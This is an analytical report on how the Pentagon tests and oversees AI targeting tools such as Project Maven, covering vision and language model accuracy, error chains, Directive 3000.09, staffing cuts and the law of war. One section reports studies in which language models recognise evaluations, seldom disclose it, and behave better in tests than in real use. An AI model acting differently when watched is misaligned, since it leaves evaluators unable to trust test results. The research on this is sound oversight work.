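The Pentagon's tools for testing vision models grew out of this work. They include test harnesses, programs that run a model on a set of images and score it, and a testing template developed by Jane Pinelis, Maven's former head of testing. The Pentagon has since published playbooks for testing AI and set up a bulk purchasing agreement through which government bodies can hire commercial testers.

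### Why language models are harder to test

Testers can check a vision model's output against the labels on the test images, but an officer can ask a language model almost anything, and most of those requests have no set answer to check against.

The National Academies distinguish a single element, such as a target detector, from an independent system that people operate through fixed controls. They class Project Maven as an independent system. A "joint cognitive system", in which a person and the software work out a task together, is the hardest to test because the test has to include the person. The National Academies warned in 2023 that adding a chatbot could lead people to expect this kind of teamwork from software that cannot provide it. Claude was added to the Maven Smart System in late 2024.

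Small changes in a request can change a language model's answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every variant. The researchers built the test around questions that some model had already got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday use. Still, an officer who asks a question only once won't know whether another wording would have changed the answer.

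In targeting, how a user words a question to a language model matters even when the model makes no error. "What do we know about this facility?" calls for a description, while "Is there any reason to doubt that this facility is still military?" calls for details that raise doubt, such as an old date or a stray remark. A test that used only the second question would overstate the model's safety for users who ask the first.

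Many tasks also have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same file can have almost no sentences in common, so graders have to decide what a summary must contain, and they may disagree. The DASH results depended on such judgements, because someone had to decide whether each plan was viable.

Testers can plant errors so that they know the right answers in advance. benvanroo proposes giving a language model files with entries that testers know to be out of date, and counting how often it flags them. If 50 of 200 files contain an outdated entry and the model flags 60 files, 40 of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Testers can use these figures to compare versions of the model, as they do with detectors. He suggests similar tests for missed schools and hospitals, for guesses presented as fact, and for accuracy when time is short. These tests are sensible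 and would be inexpensive, but they do not cover mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Another difficulty is that recent language models can often tell when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported on 2 December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In earlier tests by the institute, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so reading its answers would rarely have revealed it. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its test transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation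 awareness* (2026), which criticises Anthropic for not saying how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A language model that reasons about what a test is looking for does not necessarily behave better in the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned this way respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models, but they did not give a dependable estimate of how often a model would misbehave after release.

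These studies concern misconduct such as getting round restrictions, and their findings may not apply to summaries of intelligence files. But a model could easily recognise a file with an invented town and an unusually tidy contradiction as a test, and it might check for old dates more carefully there than in the hundreds of real files it handles in a day. Ordinary detectors do not have this problem, because they draw the same boxes on the same image in a laboratory and in a war.

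The Pentagon's methods for testing language models are less well documented than those for vision, and the published results are often about speed. According to a Pentagon report, an assistant called AskSage and a new civilian layer in the Maven Smart System cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified this claim and that a faster check isn't necessarily a better one. They add that the companies that make the models mostly set their own safety tests. Those tests leave out military decision support and the law of war.

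### Models that read both images and text

Many recent language models also accept pictures, so an officer could give one a satellite image and ask what a building in it is. This use combines the characteristics in both columns of the table, including both kinds of error.

Models are weaker at vision than at language. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in their test, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text. If that share held for a model that is right 97% of the time, it would make about two visual mistakes in every 100 answers. Models have improved markedly on this test over six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

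Other recent tests point the same way:

- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and put 53% down to perception and 5% to reasoning. Most of the rest involved things the picture only implied.
- *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 380 failures by three of the strongest models. In 152 of them, the model had misjudged size, distance, overlap or position in the flat image. Asked which glass held the most water, for example, a model picked the nearest because it looked the largest.

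Size is one of the main ways to tell a car from a lorry in an overhead image. Satellite images usually come with a known scale, which makes the danger smaller than the example of the glasses suggests, but only if the model uses that scale.

Speed is another reason to keep ordinary detectors. benvanroo notes that a detector can process more than 80 frames a second, while a language model takes seconds for one image. At three seconds a frame, one copy of the model would need 90 days to process one day of drone video recorded at 30 frames a second. It makes more sense to search the video with a detector and then use the language model on the few images that matter. A language model might well have identified the painted playground at Minab.

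That second look is useful only if the model's answer depends on the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions, screens out those that a model could answer from the text or from general knowledge. In targeting, the text is usually a file that already names the building. If a model repeats the label "naval facility" from the file without using the image, it adds no evidence, but the officer now seems to have confirmation from imagery. Testers could check for this by showing a model each image twice, with "naval facility" in one file and "primary school" in the other, and counting how often its description changes.

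### How errors combine

When a language model reports on detections, its errors add to the detector's. Suppose that 85% of a detector's marks are right and that the language model reports a mark faithfully 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of reports that are both faithful and based on a correct detection is:

0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Of 100 reports, about 19 would then be wrong in one way or another. (This ignores the rare case in which a garbled report of a wrong detection happens to be true.)

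If the language model garbled only detections that were already wrong, the result would be 85%, and if it garbled only correct ones, it would be 80%. The true figure must lie between the two, so whether the two systems' errors are independent can change it by at most five percentage points.

Errors are more likely in longer chains of steps. Ohlund said that generating courses of action, which DASH-3 tested, is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97% of the time, independently, only about 67% of plans would be error-free. A person who catches mistakes along the way would raise that figure, which is a good reason to put checks between the steps as well as at the end.

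A check is much more useful when it is independent. In the Lavender example, an independent second source removed most of the errors from a list. Suppose instead that 85 of 100 detections are right, and the second source is a summary that a language model wrote from those same detections. The summary confirms all 100, so precision stays at 85%, but every target appears to have two sources. An analyst can discover this only by tracing the summary back to its origin, which is another reason for each statement to link to its source.

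The same problem affects the search for patterns over time, which language models also do in the Maven Smart System. If a water tank in a yard looks like a launcher, the detector may mark it every day. The language model would then report a launcher that never moves, and the repetition would make the mistake look better supported. Three detections on three days would be very convincing if errors were independent, since a detector that is wrong 15% of the time would be wrong on all three only about 0.3% of the time, but here the same water tank causes all three errors.

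### Testing the people and the tempo

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey argue that tests for military targeting should cover the model together with its data, interface, users, command structure and the speed at which everyone works. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when staff must handle thousands of its outputs in seconds. Company tests do little to measure over-reliance, people's tendency to fix on the first answer they see, or the skills they lose when software does their work. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that the whole system works within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

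The argument is mainly about language models, but it applies to machine vision too. In the Army's 2021 test, people and software together were more precise than either alone, and nobody could have worked out the combined figure from the separate ones. The combined figure also came from people who had about an hour. If they had accepted every box, precision would have been no better than the software's 44%.

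Shoker and Dorsey write that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them. This part of the argument applies less to machine vision, because the yellow boxes it draws are not designed to please users. Even so, people can evidently come to defer to a vision system after a run of correct boxes. The officer who ended up clicking "accept" over and over had begun as a sceptic, and GZERO Media reports that he had little idea why the software had flagged each target.

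The larger difference is that testers can learn more about a vision system than about a language model before they involve users. If a detector's recall in snow is 30%, an army can decide not to use it there without staging an exercise. A language model's score on a fixed set of questions is a much poorer guide to how it will answer officers' questions. The case for trials with real users is therefore stronger for language models, but it also holds for machine vision.

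The obvious objection is the staff time a trial would take. A basic trial might give each crew 200 targets with 20 planted mistakes. Some crews would work at 30 targets an hour and others at 80, the rates a senior targeting officer gave for work without and with Maven. The slower crews would need almost seven hours and the faster ones two and a half. If one slow crew caught 14 mistakes and one fast crew caught 10, the difference could easily be luck, but a difference of 140 to 100 out of 200 across ten crews at each speed would be hard to attribute to luck. Twenty crews is a lot of trained people to borrow for a day, but a military that planned strikes on thousands of targets should be able to spare them.

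Crews in such a trial would know they were being tested and would probably look harder than usual. Airport security services have the same problem, so some insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see on ordinary shifts. An army could similarly insert false detections into analysts' daily work, provided the software removed each one as soon as the analyst accepted or rejected it, before it could reach anyone with a weapon.

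## Oversight inside the US Department of Defense

The people who could order such trials for Maven mostly work inside the US Defense Department. The department's strictest rule on AI is about weapons and probably does not cover Maven. Its ethical principles do, but they are loosely worded and only a few staff promote them. The department has also cut the offices that test new systems and those that try to prevent civilian deaths, and its leaders argue that moving slowly is the greater danger.

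### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days and called for yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in September. The department does not seem to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. (It could also have approved one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine that April.)

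The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Reviews under the directive check that a weapon's design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story on NDTV.

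The phrase is weaker than a requirement to keep a human in the loop, which would mean that a drone whose software finds a launcher waits for an operator to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless an operator stops it. The directive requires neither arrangement. A commander could in principle satisfy it by choosing an area, a time and a type of target, then letting the drone find and attack targets without supervision.

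According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. Some flexibility is reasonable. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles has seconds, and making them approve each interception could sink the ship, while a team choosing a building to bomb usually has days. But a standard this flexible is hard to fail, and outsiders cannot tell from the phrase what the Pentagon would refuse to approve.

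CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the words "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy, at least before the 2023 revision. Yet a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe current practice, but commanders can change a practice without amending any rule, and people can disagree about which decisions are "critical".

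The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles and a full-page flowchart of the decisions a new weapon must pass, but no ban, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a policy but called this one an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both the headline and the criticism are understandable, because a flowchart makes a review harder to skip but also shows programme managers how to get a weapon approved.

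The directive's idea of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, is especially hard to apply to machine vision. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm that arrives 20 minutes after somebody chose such a formation, by which time the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, a tank could by then be up to 10 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A detector can recognise a tank, but it cannot normally determine whether that tank belonged to the formation. If the swarm attacks every tank it finds in the circle, its software is arguably selecting the targets, which would make the weapon autonomous rather than semi-autonomous even though its code has not changed.

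### Whether the directive covers Maven

The directive covers functions in weapon systems. People using Maven's detectors and the Maven Smart System still choose the target and the weapon, so both probably fall outside the directive's review. Even if the department treated the Maven Smart System and a connected missile launcher as a single weapon system, the combination would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected each target, and the senior review is meant for autonomous weapons.

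The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists an Army project called Cyclops, which uses machine vision to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle. Because the vehicle carries weapons, the directive applies to its autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. The directive probably wouldn't apply if the same detector marked the same target on a map in a headquarters, even though the headquarters can order a much larger strike.

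Just Security notes that the directive's definitions centre on the weapon, while in the war in Iran AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired. It calls for the update to specify where such systems belong. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and senior officials could not scrutinise each one as closely as a new autonomous weapon. A review limited to software that nominates, identifies or ranks targets would be much smaller, including Maven but excluding, for example, software that schedules truck repairs.

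Such a review could examine how long people have to check each target and how often they reject one. The directive's test of whether the design allows judgement is less useful here, because the Maven Smart System lets a user reject any detection and would pass even if nobody ever rejected one.

### Targeting doctrine and legal review

Joint targeting doctrine applies whether or not software helped to find the target, so it covers Maven. The latest public edition is from 2018, but the Joint Staff revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026. Bloomberg saw the April version, which is unclassified but unpublished.

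A new chapter on the future describes a shift from humans starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages are predictions and do not authorise anyone to hand decisions over to AI today. Still, a planner who wants to automate a step can now cite official doctrine in support.

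The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also suggests that AI could check whether information is true by comparing several sources. Some Central Command staff wrongly believed Maven was already doing this before Minab. Commanders remain responsible for what they strike, even when they use AI tools.

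Department policy requires lawyers to review a new weapon for compliance with the law of war before the military fields it. Software that marks images is not clearly a weapon, so Maven may never have needed that review. Lawyers also advise commanders on particular targets at the validation step. These include targets that Maven helped to produce, but the target file the lawyers work from may not show that a detector was involved or give its confidence score.

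A legal review of the detectors themselves would be useful. It could examine how often they miss civilians, in which conditions they fail and whether commanders will know, none of which a lawyer can work out from a single target.

The military may also have fewer lawyers to consult, or more cautious ones. Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps during the war with Iran, and they quote him describing safety and legal practices as operational risks. He is right that legal advice can slow a strike, but that is sometimes its purpose.

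### The ethical principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They apply to its AI in and out of combat, so they cover machine vision used as decision support.

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
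- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

"Reliable" is probably the most demanding of these principles for Maven. Developers trained a detector in Afghanistan and the military then used it in the Philippines, which was arguably outside its defined use unless that use was "finding vehicles" anywhere. The "traceable" principle is about understanding how a system works. It does not clearly require a record of the system's part in each strike, so it may not prevent Central Command from having "no way of knowing" whether software helped choose a target.

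In 2021 a department memo turned the principles into six tenets of what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring after release. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the programme, told NPR that the memo signals what the department should do but is not a formal instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

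GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, whose uses included automatic target recognition, the job Maven's detectors do. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. But officials from four projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after release. Officials from six had identified risks in using their projects in real operations.

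The figure of three out of ten comes from a small sample. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random from all 378, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answer is still worrying for machine vision, because distribution shift often appears only after release. For example, snow may make a detector less accurate, and a team that does not know who will monitor the detector does not know who will notice.

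Identifying risks in a target-recognition system is a good sign, because a team that finds none has probably not looked carefully.

### Three people for 378 projects

The Responsible AI Division is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is in charge of AI at the Pentagon. In 2023 the division had permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. Three people working 250 days a year would have about two days for each of the 378 projects, while ten would have nearly seven. Either way, they would have little time to examine the inner workings of a vision model, so the division has to work mainly through guidance and training.

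A working council that brings together staff from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

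By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in its Responsible AI plan, though this count gives a minor training document the same weight as a major testing policy. GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing. The department agreed but had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems.

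One of those problems is knowing who works on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that need AI skills, so it is hard to say whether ten staff would be enough.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. That is a good answer to the claim that the tenets merely slow things down, because the same test would reveal that a detector with 30% recall in snow is both an ethical problem and a bad detector.

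### Accrediting and labelling vision models

In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's vision models, announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models used for intelligence from imagery and maps. The programme is meant to judge each model against a common standard, so that a command receiving one does not have to rely only on the supplier's claims.

For machine vision, this looks more useful than the weapons directive because it examines the detector itself. But a certificate would need to list precision and recall for each sensor, season and type of ground, because passing a test on summer images is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in winter.

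If an agency retrained each of two dozen models every month, it would have 288 new versions a year to accredit. A full review of every version would either delay fixes to the models that soldiers need or become a formality. A sensible compromise would be to test every update on withheld images and require a full review only when the model's results get worse or its intended use changes.

The NGA's roles also overlap awkwardly, since it both manages the models and accredits them. It may be the only body with the images and specialists to accredit them properly, so outsiders could not easily take over accreditation. Publishing the results, or at least showing them to auditors, would help more.

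The agency's other measure is the standard disclosure for AI-made products that Whitworth described in 2025. This label is most useful when analysts count sources, because they can see from it that a detection and a report generated from it may be one piece of evidence. To be sure, they would need the label to identify the original image. They will also stop noticing the label if it appears on nearly everything.

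### Who has managed Maven

Maven has changed hands several times, and responsibility for its detectors has often been separate from responsibility for the screen that displays them. CSIS describes the main moves:

| Date | Change | Maven Smart System | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Maven begins | No platform yet | Under secretary for intelligence |
| 2022 | The department splits the programme | Chief Digital and AI Office pays for licences and runs text functions | NGA |
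| March 2026 | Deputy secretary orders the platform's move | Chief Digital and AI Office takes full oversight | NGA |

The 2022 split made some sense because the NGA knows satellite images and the Chief Digital and AI Office was better placed to run a platform for the whole military. But the split also made it harder to assign responsibility for errors. If a detector gives a farm building a score of 0.9 and the platform presents it as a likely launcher, the NGA can say that users should check it, and the platform's managers can say that they only displayed what they received.

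In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department 30 days to move oversight of the platform fully to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He also told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to study where to put it permanently, possibly in a new office for CJADC2, the project to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. In April, GAO reported that the NGA was using Maven's machine vision to find potential targets for people to assess, so the memo does not seem to have moved the models out of that agency.

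The Chief Digital and AI Office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, had been placed under Michael the previous August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In October 2026, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried a notice from a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System. This appears to be the same office under a new name.

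These moves put the platform and the Responsible AI Division in one organisation. That could make it easier for the division's staff to get answers about Maven, but those three people would also have to challenge the flagship product of their own office, whose leaders want it to spread quickly. Maven's history is fairly good evidence for what Republican congressman Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025, that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

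### Two "programs of record"

Maven became a "program of record" in 2023 and again in 2026, but the two decisions were about different things. A program of record is an acquisition programme that the Pentagon has formally approved and entered in its budget. It normally has a manager, documented requirements and money planned for future years, whereas an experiment can end when its sponsor moves on.

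The 2023 decision covered the NGA's part of Maven, which includes the vision models, while Feinberg's March 2026 memo covered the Maven Smart System. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

Neither decision certifies that Maven is accurate. Formal status can still help with oversight, because it gives auditors and testers requirements to compare the product with. NGA officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. The officials learned that without such requirements they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts.

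There was a trade-off, since formal requirements written in 2017 would probably have described the wrong product. The later approach is better. Maven officials also told GAO that they had given several suppliers small contracts and tested their models before committing to bigger ones. This limits the cost of a bad choice and gives the government results to compare.

Ownership of data and software has been another difficulty. Maven officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out what rights the government needed, and afterwards still wanted more training. These rights affect accuracy, because if a supplier owns the labels on the training images, the government may have to pay for them twice to let a competitor try to build a better model or an independent tester find out why a model fails.

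The department did not require officials to record such lessons for other programmes. GAO recommended that it should, and the department agreed. An earlier evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, in January 2022, examined how staff monitored and managed Maven's contracts. Like GAO's findings on Maven, it dealt with whether the software was bought properly. Neither covered how often the detectors are right, which testers would normally measure.

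### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) advises the defense secretary on whether weapons and other military systems work in realistic conditions. Developers test whether a system meets its specification, while operational testers check whether ordinary crews can do their job with it when tired, short of time and facing an opponent who hides.

Maven needs that kind of test, but it is hard to find evidence that the office has done one. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists ten department-wide programmes, including the F-35 fighter, a health records system and an older command system. Maven is not on that list or among the 28 entries for the Army, where the Maven Smart System was developed. Timing may explain part of this, because the report covers the year to September 2025 and the platform became a program of record in March 2026. But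 it does not explain the absence of the vision models, whose programme already had that status. Any testing may also be classified.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant work there that the law did not require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless.

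The case for cutting repeated tests is reasonable. If a developer has already measured a detector's recall in fog on images the supplier never saw, a second team gains little by repeating the measurement. The office now plans to use data from contractors' tests, developers' tests and early use, and to reduce the separation between those stages. This should help testers find problems sooner, when they are cheaper to fix.

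Testers may end up depending on the people whose work they are supposed to judge. The government caught Maven's faulty model update in 2019 or 2020 because it had its own test images. A smaller office can still insist on having such images, but it will have fewer people to notice when they are missing.

Some of the office's plans would suit Maven well. It says it is taking a leading role in coordinating assessments of whole kill chains that involve several services, and it wants better surveys of operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Analysts might admit in a survey that reviewing hundreds of yellow boxes bores them, but they are less likely to know how many false boxes they missed. To measure that, the office would also need to plant errors.

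The White House memorandum may bring more testing. It requires national security AI to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read literally, this is a demanding rule for machine vision, and the experimental recogniser that fell to 25% accuracy with a new sensor would have failed it. But the memorandum sets no minimum score. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, some of which may be classified.

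It also leaves enforcement largely to the people using the systems. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations discuss how accountability for AI rests with the military chain of command rather than an outside regulator. Commanders know their missions better than a regulator would, but they are also under pressure to strike quickly. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old intelligence.

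### The civilian protection centre

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence helps American commands plan operations with less harm to civilians and learn from cases where civilians were harmed. Its work can cover strikes that used machine vision because it deals with civilian harm regardless of how the target was found.

The centre shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, according to the department's annual report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. They describe this as a cut of about two-thirds, but these figures give a cut of about 78%. The department also reduced, reorganised or ended civilian protection work elsewhere, including at Central Command.

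The same report says the centre helped build the AskSage assistant and the civilian layer in the Maven Smart System. The claimed 97% saving in time spent validating civilian information comes from that layer.

If that figure held everywhere, could nine people do the work of 40? Let *s* be the share of the centre's work that consists of this kind of validation. The time needed for the same total work would fall to:

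1 − 0.97*s*

Nine people can manage only if this is no more than 9 ÷ 40, or 0.225, so *s* must be at least 80%. That seems unlikely for a centre that also trains staff, advises commands and studies past strikes. And the figure comes from a single exercise.

Speed alone would not have helped at Minab either, because a tool that checked only the old database would have misidentified the school as a military building within seconds. A better test would be to plant 50 schools and clinics with out-of-date labels in an exercise and count how many the staff found with and without the new tools. If they found more with the tools and took 97% less time, the Pentagon would have a very good case for using the tools widely.

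Shoker and Dorsey ask why the military was not already using the tools if they protect civilians. That question is a little unfair to the people who had only just built them. They also ask what evidence shows better outcomes for civilians, which is harder to answer. They fear that the pressure for speed that drives targeting is now shaping civilian protection too.

The April targeting doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm, despite the cuts. The Joint Staff called this a "key update". Written guidance is useful, especially for officers who joined after the counterterrorism wars. But the department has fewer people to update the no-strike list and examine satellite images than it had when it wrote the previous edition.

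Hegseth's general argument for moving faster is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", and complained that staffing and committee cycles take months or years. He is right that delay can be dangerous, because American forces who wait two years for a working detector may be killed by attacks from launchers it would have found.

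That is a much better argument for shortening approvals than for cutting the civilian protection centre. The centre's 31 lost posts are a tiny saving for a department that employs millions, and removing them speeds up strikes only if the staff had been delaying them. They could not have delayed strikes at Minab, because the civilian harm review was optional and nobody carried it out.

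## Oversight by legislatures, suppliers, allies and international law

The law of armed conflict, Congress, suppliers and allies can also limit how the Pentagon uses machine vision. Most of their rules concern either the commander who orders a strike or weapons that choose their own targets, so they often don't cover software that only recommends targets. The people who could object to a detector rarely know how accurate it is.

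### What the law requires of a detection

International humanitarian law binds whoever plans or orders an attack, whether or not software found the target. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Detection software mostly helps identify an object's nature. A missile launcher is military by nature, so a correct label provides most of what is needed to classify it as a military objective. An ordinary lorry becomes a target through its use, such as carrying ammunition, but an aerial image rarely shows what is under the tarpaulin.

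Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian building is not being used for military purposes. The protocol does not define doubt as a percentage, so an army cannot satisfy it just by setting a confidence threshold such as 0.8. A confidence score can also differ greatly from the actual probability, as in the earlier calibration example, where a vehicle that scored 0.9 had a 4% chance of being a launcher.

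The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends on the time and tools available, so better technology can raise the standard, as Shoker and Dorsey point out. In the invented example of 1,000 old targets, software and about four teams could recheck the doubtful ones in a day. An army with such software would struggle to argue that it had no time to check.

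Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but an operator cannot do this once a drone has lost its radio link.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A detector's precision affects both sides of that comparison. Suppose that each strike on a supposed launcher kills two bystanders on average. Then:

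bystanders killed per real launcher destroyed = 2 ÷ precision

The result is about 2 at the depot, where precision was 99%, and about 6.5 in the wider area, where precision was 31%. The second figure leaves out the people in the vehicles that were not launchers. The law does not use a formula like this, and a commander would have to verify each vehicle before considering proportionality. But a commander who does not know the detector's precision in that area can badly misjudge the expected advantage.

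The commander can stop a strike but often has to decide without seeing any accuracy figures. Outside investigators become involved only after the strike. The UN mission that called the Minab strike a war crime could not compel the United States to hand over its target file.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile plainly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets does.

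On the narrow reading, a program that draws boxes on a map does not need legal review as a weapon, because it does not itself injure anyone. Armies do not submit binoculars or weather forecasts for such review, although both inform strikes, and the commander must still apply the law to each target.

On the broad reading, "means or method" must cover something that "weapon" does not, and this could plausibly include how a force finds its targets. The same missile can do much more harm when a poor detector, rather than a trained analyst, proposes its targets.

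The broad reading is more convincing for a detector in Maven's role. The detector labels a vehicle as a launcher, and its output determines which parts of 700 square kilometres an officer will look at. Binoculars do neither. The objection about weather forecasts is fair, but a state could meet it by limiting its reviews to targeting software.

Such a review could set conditions on a detector's use, such as no use in snow until the developers have tested it there, or no use for marking people. It would seldom find a detector lawful or unlawful in itself. Updates complicate these reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to them, included existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Retraining a tank detector on winter images arguably does not alter its function, but teaching it to mark people does.

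Russia, Ukraine, Britain and nearly all of NATO are parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. The United States and Israel, the two countries whose AI targeting is best documented, are not parties, and neither is Iran, so Article 36 does not bind them. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution still bind them as customary law, but states dispute whether the duty to review new weapons is also customary law. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

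Even where Article 36 applies, each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The state's own lawyers see the evidence, and only its government can stop the deployment.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Governments there gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

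Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of using that rule to prevent progress. The UN General Assembly, which can vote by majority, is more favourable. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

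The new mandate is still an advance, because the expert group had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. But *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes those elements as concerning systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. Maven falls outside that definition because a person approves each target, even if an officer approves 80 an hour and looks at each one only briefly.

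Russia's V2U would probably fall within it, and Ukraine's middle-strike drones would too if the Defence Ministry's description of them is complete. A drone that follows a target its operator has marked probably would not.

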